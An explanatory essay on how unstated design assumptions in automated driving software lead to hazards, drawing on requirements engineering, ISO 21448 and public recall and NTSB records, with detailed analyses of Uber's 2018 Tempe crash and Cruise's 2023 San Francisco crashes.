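# Designers' Assumptions About Where Hazards Can Appear in Automated Driving

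## How a driving system comes to hold assumptions about what can happen

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, uses one to run taxis on public streets with nobody at the wheel. The designers of such a system have to settle in advance which kinds of things exist on the road, where each of them can be, how they move, and what matters most when two concerns conflict. Their answers end up in the software, maps and training data, and most of them hold nearly all the time. But some are never written down as claims that a colleague could dispute. If the design is safe only when such a claim is true, the claim is an unstated assumption.

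Unstated assumptions often become apparent only when a vehicle encounters a situation that contradicts them. In the United States, the public record of this is often a safety recall, a formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driverless cars, the remedy is often a software update. Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

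### The chain from sensors to steering

The chain starts with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Somebody has to decide where to mount them and how high they should reach. Suppose a team covers the space from the road surface up to one metre, because whatever a car might hit stands on the ground. A steel beam that hangs from a crane at windscreen height is then out of view. (This example is an invention, as are the next five.)

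Perception software turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and class. The classes come from a label set, the fixed list that developers train the model to output. If the label set contains only car, truck, bus, motorcycle, bicycle and pedestrian, it has no class for a horse and rider on a country lane. Depending on the design, the model outputs the nearest class, perhaps "motorcycle", or treats the animal as background.

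The prediction module then estimates where each detected object will go. It relies on the class that perception supplied, so it predicts that the horse will move like a motorcycle and doesn't account for the horse shying sideways at a plastic bag. The module's motion rules add further assumptions. A team might have it predict that every pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line at their present speed. That works for most people on most streets, but fails for a child who drops a glove halfway across and turns back for it.

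Many systems also carry a detailed map, which the company prepares in advance. Suppose the mapmakers record everything between the kerbs as drivable. If a café puts tables in the parking bay outside its door every May, the map will still show open road there.

The planner uses all this to choose the vehicle's path and speed. It has to trade some aims against others, and their ranking reflects somebody's opinion about what matters. If "do not block the junction" ranks above "leave a metre and a half beside a cyclist", a car caught in the middle of a junction will squeeze past a cyclist to get out of the junction. Both rules are sensible, but whoever ranked them this way was probably thinking about a queue of cars.

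Before release, the developer runs the software against a scenario library, a stored collection of traffic situations. A team could write four hundred tunnel tests and have the lights working in every one. Software built on the assumption that tunnels are lit could pass all of them, because none covers a power cut. The missing test removes a chance to find that assumption, but does not create it.

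Each stage passes on less information than it received. The planner in this sketch receives labelled boxes without the original image, so it cannot correct a label that went wrong two stages earlier. Some developers instead train a single network to do several of these jobs at once. The assumptions are then implicit in the training examples, where they are harder to identify. As Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues observed in *Setting AI in context* (2022), the choice of training and validation data limits a model, often implicitly, to the context that those data represent.

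Engineers use the word ontology for the set of object types, places, relations and behaviours that a system can represent. A longer ontology does not guarantee that the system will handle cases like the horse or the café tables. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch warned developers against infinitely detailed ontologies that still miss the properties, or combinations of properties, on which safety depends. Burton calls the underlying difficulty "open context", meaning that a road environment is too complex, and changes too much, for anyone to specify it fully at design time.

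### Correct software in a world it does not fit

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system has to achieve, has a compact notation for this problem. It goes back to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, whose framework appeared in 1997 under the title "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

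K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, or what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which describes how the machine behaves. K is the domain knowledge, or domain assumptions, which means claims about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K together.

In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Jackson located every requirement in the environment, outside the machine, so R for a car is about people and other vehicles, never about variables in a program. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* uses Zave and Jackson's definition of the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Somebody has to judge what is relevant, and a wrong judgement keeps a hazard out of K, S and R.

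A worked case, again invented:

- R: the car never hits a cyclist while turning right.
- S: before turning right, the car checks the cycle lane for anything approaching from behind, and waits if it finds something.
- K: cyclists ride in the same direction as the cars beside them.

If K is true, meeting S guarantees R. Suppose a cyclist rides the wrong way down the lane, towards the front of the car. The software checks behind the car, finds nothing and turns. It has met S exactly, and it will still pass every test of S, because the error is in K, which those tests don't check. The derivation is valid, but it guarantees nothing on a street where one of its premises is false. The car may still miss the cyclist, by luck or because another part of the software brakes.

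Engineers who discover the false premise can rewrite S so that the car looks both ways along the lane. Or they can leave S unchanged and make K true again by keeping the car off streets with cycle lanes. Restricting the car in this way is one use of an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system is designed to work.

The premise is harder to discover than to repair, partly because of what makes a specification useful. According to Jackson, a specification gives programmers enough information to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. A supplier can therefore hand S to a team that never sees K. Heyn and colleagues found something similar in practice when they interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving. One concern was that engineers make assumptions about the operating context without documenting them as assumptions, so later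 developers find it difficult to tell them from facts. The study's typical example is an assumption that a measured quantity behaves linearly, which is close to the rule that failed for the child with the glove.

Thirteen people is a small sample, and seven of them worked for two supplier companies. The interviews are good evidence that the practice exists but do not show how common it is, and they are not direct evidence about the robotaxi companies.

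### A zero that no evidence can move

Some assumptions give way when the sensors contradict them and others do not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the difference comes from. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

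If a driving system gives the hypothesis "there is a pedestrian here" a prior probability of 0.001, the prior odds are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001001. A sensor reading with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises the odds to about 10.01 and the probability to 10.01/11.01, or about 0.91. A planner that brakes when the probability is above 0.5 would brake.

If the same hypothesis has a prior of 0, its odds remain 0, because ten thousand times 0 is 0. More readings of the same strength don't change this.

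| Prior probability | After one reading | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.99999 | above 0.999999 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The later columns treat the readings as independent, which successive frames from one camera are not.)

In the middle row, the designer puts the chance of a pedestrian at one in a billion. That is far too low for most streets, but three strong readings are enough to correct it. Readings can correct any estimate that is too low, unless it is exactly zero.

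This is an idealisation, since perception networks do not generally keep a single number for "pedestrian here" and multiply it by 10,000. But a design can have the effect of a zero even if nobody entered one. A class that is missing from the label set can never be the output, however clear the image. A filter that discards detections in certain places, perhaps to suppress false alarms from roadside signs, keeps every object in those places out of the output.

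Such zeros reflect what database theorists call the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the records do not contain as false. If no Meyer appears on a company's payroll, no Meyer works there. That is reasonable for a payroll, because the company controls who goes on it. The open-world assumption treats a missing record as a gap in knowledge, so a Meyer may or may not work there. A driving system makes the closed-world assumption whenever it treats a stretch of road as empty because the object list shows nothing there, or has to fit each object into one of a fixed set of classes.

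Designers can loosen these assumptions by adding a class for unknown objects, or by having the planner avoid anything solid that the lidar detects, whatever its label. This helps a good deal, but a car that stopped for every puff of steam or drifting carrier bag would be useless, so someone still has to decide which unknown things are worth avoiding, based on their beliefs about the world.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

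The car industry's standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as failing hardware or a software error that makes a system depart from its intended function. Its premise is that the intended function is safe. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazardous behaviour in systems that have no such fault. The causes it lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. In the standard's terms, a triggering condition is a condition in the world, such as the wrong-way cyclist, that makes a system behave dangerously although nothing in it is broken.

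The standard also has a term for something close to a specification that works only while K holds. The 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO circulated for comment, defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour in combination with a triggering condition. One of the draft's examples is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. ISO added that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life.

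That last distinction, crossed with whether a scenario is safe, gives the four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The work consists largely of moving scenarios out of Area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this process for a simulation tool. When a generated layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the tool flags an Area 3 scenario. Safety engineers then treat the scenario as known and unsafe (Area 2) and develop a mitigation that moves it to Area 1. The wrong-way cyclist would be handled similarly. After a collision or a near miss, an engineer's report would lead to a new version of S.

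Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3, so developers have to argue about how large it is. The standards body ASAM writes in *Automotive Industry Insights* that ISO 21448 is founded on proof that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely to occur. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the residual risk from these unknown scenarios meets set criteria, and must keep monitoring vehicles in the field.

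"Unknown" here has to mean unknown to the developer. Wrong-way riding may be familiar to every cyclist in a city and still belong in Area 3. Burton's description of unknown unknowns in the University of York post is consistent with this, since it includes phenomena that designers cannot predict and those they fail to recognise as an influence on the vehicle.

A situation that is rare on the road differs from one that is common on the road but missing from the design. People often call both "edge cases", but the term is more useful for a situation at or beyond the limits of what the design provided for, whether or not it is rare. In a fleet that drives a million miles a week, a situation that occurs once in ten million miles will come up about every ten weeks, and a careful company could miss it through years of small-scale testing. More test mileage is a reasonable way to find it. A situation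 that occurs once every thousand miles will come up a thousand times a week. If the design leaves it out, the company had probably already driven enough miles to find it, but nobody asked about it, or no log recorded the event under a heading anyone would search for.

Companies tend to describe how often a hazard occurs. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), on collisions with a pickup truck being towed at an angle, calls such encounters "exceptionally rare". That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the design allowed for a towed vehicle that is out of line with the vehicle towing it.

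### Three grades of attribution

Outsiders seldom see the source code or design documents, so a claim about what a company assumed should be labeled with its basis. The grades "stated", "implied" and "inferred" are enough for the public record.

An assumption is *stated* when investigators or the company itself have named it, as US crash investigators did after Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, where the design made no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on stopped school buses, also qualifies because the company itself disclosed the ranking of priorities. It wrote that it had designed the ADS to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. After a change to the prediction method, the software classified the vehicle as impeding a school bus and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

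An assumption is *implied* when the company has published the conditions for a failure and those conditions are hard to explain without the assumption. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for a car to hit a pole. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface; perception had given it a low damage score; it lay in the car's intended path; and there was no other object near it that the car would have avoided. Waymo did not write that it had expected a mapped edge or a high damage score to keep its cars away from poles, but the conditions suggest that it had.

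Everything else is inferred. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with gates and chains to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection. That wording fits equally well with a label set that had no entry for a chain across a driveway and with software that detected the chain but responded badly.

Grades apply to individual claims rather than whole incidents, so one recall can support claims of different grades. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed its cars' entries into freeway construction zones to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The report states that both problems are part of the defect, but any claim about which one led a particular car into a construction zone is an inference.

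The form that manufacturers file with NHTSA has a field headed "Description of the cause", but Waymo did not use it to explain these recalls. It entered "NR", for "not reported", in the reports on the towed truck, the pole and the gates. It left the field blank in the school bus report and in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads. It also left the field blank in the freeway report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), both in the original of 17 June and in the amended version of 2 July, which it filed after the new software had reached every affected car.

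In the 2015 edition of the federal rules, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), the first eight items that a report must contain include the defect, the safety risk, the chronology and the remedy, but not a cause, so its omission should not be read as concealment. Waymo is not the only company to omit it. Cruise, the former robotaxi unit of General Motors, entered "NR" in two recalls from 2023, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* on a collision with a bus and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* on its cars' behaviour after a crash. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox left the field blank in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on heavy smoke. But Zoox had filled it in a year earlier, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), so companies can give a cause when they choose to.

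Readers therefore have to work out the cause of Waymo's recalls from the defect description, the chronology and the remedy. These are enough in the school bus report, because Waymo explained the conflict of priorities in the defect description and described the remedy as a change to how those priorities were ranked. In the gates report, Waymo described the remedy as "a new software update" without explaining what it changed.

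## Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe and pedestrians outside crosswalks

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 on which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own automated driving system (ADS). An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated vehicle.

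The public record of this crash is much more detailed than a recall form. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs and a playback of the sensor data from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describe how the software worked.

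### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing in front of the car from left to right, walking from the central median towards the kerb. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) further north.

The perception software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB set out the logged events in a table, condensed here:

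| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and static |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
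| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the paths the software predicted for Herzberg overlapped the car's own, so it did not plan to avoid her. It then classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds it again classified her as a bicycle, now fully in the lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software detected an emergency but was designed to delay braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and set up a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked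 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly before then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The sources differ on a few details that don't affect the overall account. The text of the NTSB's automation report gives the system's first classification of the pedestrian as "other", but the report's table and the final report both give it as "vehicle". Fortune (2018), reporting the preliminary findings, said the system recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The ADS logged no sensor or system failure on the trip, so the crash is the kind of case ISO 21448 addresses.

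### Goals and movement history

The prediction module used an object's goal and its tracking history. The goal was the movement typical of the object's class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. The tracking history was the series of positions at which the sensors had detected the object. If perception changed the object's class, the module discarded that history and treated the object as new.

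The NTSB did not report why Uber designed the system to disregard an object's earlier positions when its class changed. A developer could defend the rule by arguing that a change of class may mean the sensors have picked up a different object, so the old positions don't describe its movements. But the rule relies on classes being fairly stable. The system changed Herzberg's class at least seven times in under five seconds, and after most of those changes the module had no velocity for her and predicted that she would stay where she was.

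The prediction was no better even when the class briefly stayed the same. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the class remained "bicycle", so the module was building up a history again. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg moved more than a metre sideways in that second. Yet the table, which records every change of prediction, has none in that interval. The module kept predicting that a bicycle would travel in the left lane with the traffic. This suggests that a second of history was too little to outweigh the goal. Keeping the whole history from 5.6 seconds onwards would have given the module far more evidence of sideways movement, though nobody has published a test of that change by itself.

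### What the crosswalk condition limited

Press accounts from November 2019 differ on how Uber's software handled pedestrians outside crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* stated that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks* (Fink, 2019) quoted a report that the software was not designed to detect such pedestrians. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) said that Uber had not programmed the car to "recognize and react to" jaywalkers, which could mean that the car could not detect them or that it could not classify them as pedestrians.

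The stronger versions of the claim have some basis. Both NTSB documents contain a sentence saying that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Read alone, that sentence implies that the system needed a crosswalk to classify someone as a pedestrian as well as to predict their path correctly.

The rest of the NTSB's final report shows that Uber's software could classify people as pedestrians even when they were not near a crosswalk. In describing path prediction, the NTSB explained that the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but might still predict a mid-block crossing from their observed velocity if it kept detecting and classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB also wrote in its analysis chapter that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would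 not give them a goal of jaywalking. Uber later added mid-block crossing to the goals a pedestrian could have, which is consistent with this reading.

So the crosswalk condition limited the goal. The NTSB attributed the software's separate failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The bicycle at her side may have made her harder to classify, as may her position in a traffic lane if the classifier took position into account, but both explanations are inferences.

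Adding a jaywalking goal alone would not have stopped the software from handling Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which weakens a popular explanation of the crash. The missing goal affected objects classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified her as one. Crossing the road mid-block was not a goal for any of the four classes. The software gave vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following it, gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary, and gave pedestrians no goal away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing path from the steady track of a correctly classified pedestrian, but not for any other class, so this was not quite the zero prior described earlier.

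The lack of provision for jaywalkers is a stated assumption, but the rules for the four classes only imply the broader assumption that anything in a lane either follows the lane or stands still.

Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to traffic, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, so legislators evidently expected some people to be where they should not be. The median had an X-shaped area of decorative brick that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash. One day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

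Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated such crossings. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, though the word elsewhere in the NTSB's report is "occasionally". Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. Jaywalking was an edge case only in that the design did not provide for it; the prediction module had no goal for jaywalkers, even though Uber's operator training covered them.

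### The one-second delay

A third design choice delayed braking after the software detected the emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) greater than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS began what Uber called action suppression, one second without braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

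Uber told the NTSB that it briefly held back the car's manoeuvres because of false alarms. A system still in development will sometimes detect a hazard that does not exist, and braking hard in response can cause a crash behind the car. The concern is reasonable, and the NTSB accepted that a brief delay can make technical sense.

The car's response after the one-second suppression was harder to defend. If braking within the two limits could then avoid the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. But suppression began only when braking within the limits could no longer avoid the collision. Another second at nearly full speed left even less room, so the collision could become avoidable only if the object moved away, the software reassessed the object, or the operator intervened. For a real hazard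 that stayed in the car's path, the rule in effect left all hard braking to the operator.

The operator got no warning when the one-second suppression of braking began. The NTSB found that the alert came only after suppression had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, although IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted the driver as it suppressed the brakes.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's automated driving system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and assuming the sensors worked ideally. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

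### How much room each choice used up

A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2a

A car traveling at 43 mph (19.2 m/s) and braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² needs 19.2² / 14, or about 26 m, to stop. The distance remaining at a given moment is roughly the speed multiplied by the time left before impact. The table shows that distance and the constant deceleration needed to stop within it.

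| Seconds before impact | Distance left (m) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 108 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 75 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 48 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 6.4 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 8.0 |

(These figures treat the speed as steady and the brakes as instant. The NTSB's own measurement of the distance at first detection, about 350 feet or 107 m, is very close.)

When the car first detected the pedestrian, it had four times the distance it needed to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 3 m short. Stopping in time would have required braking at 8.0 m/s², above the 7 m/s² limit, so the software registered an emergency.

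Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little, because Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration could increase. At the limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left, and the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 34 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. With no delay or jerk limit, braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car to about 6.8 m/s (15 mph) after 23 m. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at that speed than at 39 mph, so the jerk limit deserves more attention than it has had.

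Uber also chose the 7 m/s² limit. Police tests measured the car's braking on that stretch of road at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43 mph in just over 20 m. That is less than the 23 m available, but a brake lag of little more than a tenth of a second would use up the difference. The car also did not need to stop completely to avoid Herzberg, since she was walking. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds, and the car missed her in most runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

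The car had 108 m in which to stop when it first detected Herzberg. It covered about 85 m of that before emergency braking came into question, while the software predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Even with both of Uber's braking limits in force, the car needed about 39 m to stop, so a correct prediction any time up to two seconds before impact would have been enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had just stepped into the left-hand through lane, the car could have stopped in time by braking at 2.5 m/s², which most passengers would hardly consider hard.

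So prediction mattered more than the brakes. It is harder to determine how much the missing goal and the lost history each contributed to the prediction failure, because the unstable classification was involved in both. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the Tempe crash to illustrate this problem. An engineer who sees a wrong predicted path cannot tell from the path alone whether the prediction module made the error or received a wrong class from perception. The paper proposes asking a series of "what-if" questions, and automating the process because a driving log holds too much data to search by hand.

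### Uber's re-simulation

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran one such what-if test, replaying the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. That version kept an object's history when its classification changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and no longer suppressed braking. Uber reported that it correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. By the formula above, stopping in time would require a deceleration of about 2.4 m/s².

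The result shows that the car's sensors had collected enough information, even in the dark, to save Herzberg without a better lidar. A sensing failure would have called for different repairs.

The test can't show which change made the difference. The new version also included unlisted changes, and it classified Herzberg correctly from the start, which the old one never did. If the old software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, its prediction rules might also have used her velocity to predict that she would cross. To separate the effects, Uber would have had to rerun the crash with one change at a time, and the NTSB reported no such runs. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for six months, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to a different person on a different street.

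Replaying one crash also doesn't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily, which was the reason Uber had suppressed the brakes. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m. Lowering the speed restricted the operational design domain and made prediction errors less dangerous, but it did not correct them.

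### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB gave the software a smaller role in the crash than the account so far might suggest. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

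The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. Investigators who visited the site at night found the street lighting bright enough to see someone crossing. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

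There is also a good argument that the operator's inattention was the main cause. Everyone involved expected a system in development to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. On this view, a prediction module that assigned no goal to jaywalkers was an ordinary unfinished component, and it became dangerous only when the operator stopped watching.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. An operator who waited for the car's alert plainly could not. But Uber's procedures required her to watch the road throughout, which would have given her two to four seconds to respond. The objection is stronger when applied to staying attentive over months of uneventful driving. She had completed this route 73 times with the ADS in control, and research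 that the NTSB reviewed shows that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a US Senate committee as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) made the same point about drivers who supervise partial automation.

Uber had made the operator's job harder in the autumn of 2017 by going from two people in each car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Beene and Levin reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no standalone safety division, though Uber replied that it did have safety policies and procedures.

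Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of how to model responsibility for AI-based systems. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation, according to *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023). These outcomes do not settle whether the automated system was badly designed, because a court decides whether a person broke the law. The NTSB's rules also state that it does not assign fault or blame.

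*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) observes that the rival claims about blame in this case are answers to counterfactual questions, so they can be true together. If the operator had been watching the road, she would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed, even with the same software. If the software had predicted the crossing two seconds before impact, the car would have stopped even with the operator looking at her phone. Both failures were necessary for the crash, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

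In the previous section's notation, the requirement R was that the car should not hit people. The specification S left some hazards to the operator, including people crossing mid-block whom the software failed to track as pedestrians. S could satisfy R only if K included the premise that the operator would be watching when such a person appeared. According to the NTSB, Uber's strategy did assume that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. Uber had evidence against this assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified, through video checks that it described as infrequent, 18 operators who had broken its rule on phones. It dismissed nine, retrained the other nine, and continued testing with one operator per car.

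## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023, with a two-part bus and a person under the car

The Uber car's sensors had Elaine Herzberg in view throughout its approach. In two crashes in San Francisco in 2023, the bus or person that a Cruise robotaxi hit was partly out of sight, and the software had to estimate where the hidden part was and what it was doing. In March, the software kept using a prediction about the hidden front of a bus. In October, it lost track of a woman who had fallen in front of the bumper, and the car drove on with her underneath.

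### The hidden front of the bus

On 23 March, an articulated bus (two sections with a flexible joint between them) pulled out from a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car and then slowed. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph. No one was injured. Cruise called the damage to its car minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate. Cruise's chief executive described the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable" in a company blog post, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

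The car's sensors had picked up both sections as the bus pulled out, and the software recognised that the vehicle could bend, so it treated the sections as connected, with the rear following the predicted path of the front. Then the rear section moved across the car's view and hid the front completely. The software kept predicting that the front would move forward with the traffic and the rear would follow. When the bus braked, the car reacted to that prediction instead of the rear section's actual movement. Cruise's recall report gave three conditions for the fault: the software initially detected both sections, the rear then hid the front, and within a few seconds the bus slowed close to the car.

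The error in such a prediction grows quickly. If the bus is moving at speed *v* and starts to brake at a rate *a*, a prediction of steady movement puts the rear *vt* further along after *t* seconds. The rear has moved only *vt* − ½*at*², so the error is ½*at*². Cruise published no figures for the bus, but gentle braking at 1.5 m/s² would produce an error of 0.75 m after one second and 6.75 m after three, which is more than the length of the car.

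The software correctly treated the rear of the bus as following the front. But because the two sections are joined, the front must also be slowing down if the rear is. The software could have used the visible rear section to correct its prediction for the hidden front section. Instead, it relied on the assumption that the front section keeps moving as predicted after it goes out of sight. This is a stated assumption, because Cruise described it in both the recall report and the blog post.

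Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 but did not explain what that release was for. The date and the description of the fault suggest that it may have introduced the two-section model of a bus. If so, the added detail caused a crash that a simpler model would probably have avoided by treating the back of the bus as a box that was slowing down.

The company called the problem exceptionally rare. Its cars met buses like this every day, and it knew of no other such collision in over a million driverless miles. But that total goes back to the start of Cruise's driverless operation, and the faulty release was only ten weeks old, so only some of those miles were relevant. Cruise also ran simulations, which are better evidence for its claim, but it did not publish the numbers. The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise had updated them all by 25 March, two days after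 the crash. It said the new software would prevent a recurrence but did not describe the change.

### The October crash, second by second

Far more material is public about the second crash. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released the two reports together, with much of Exponent's redacted. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out the redactions and Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, recommended assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

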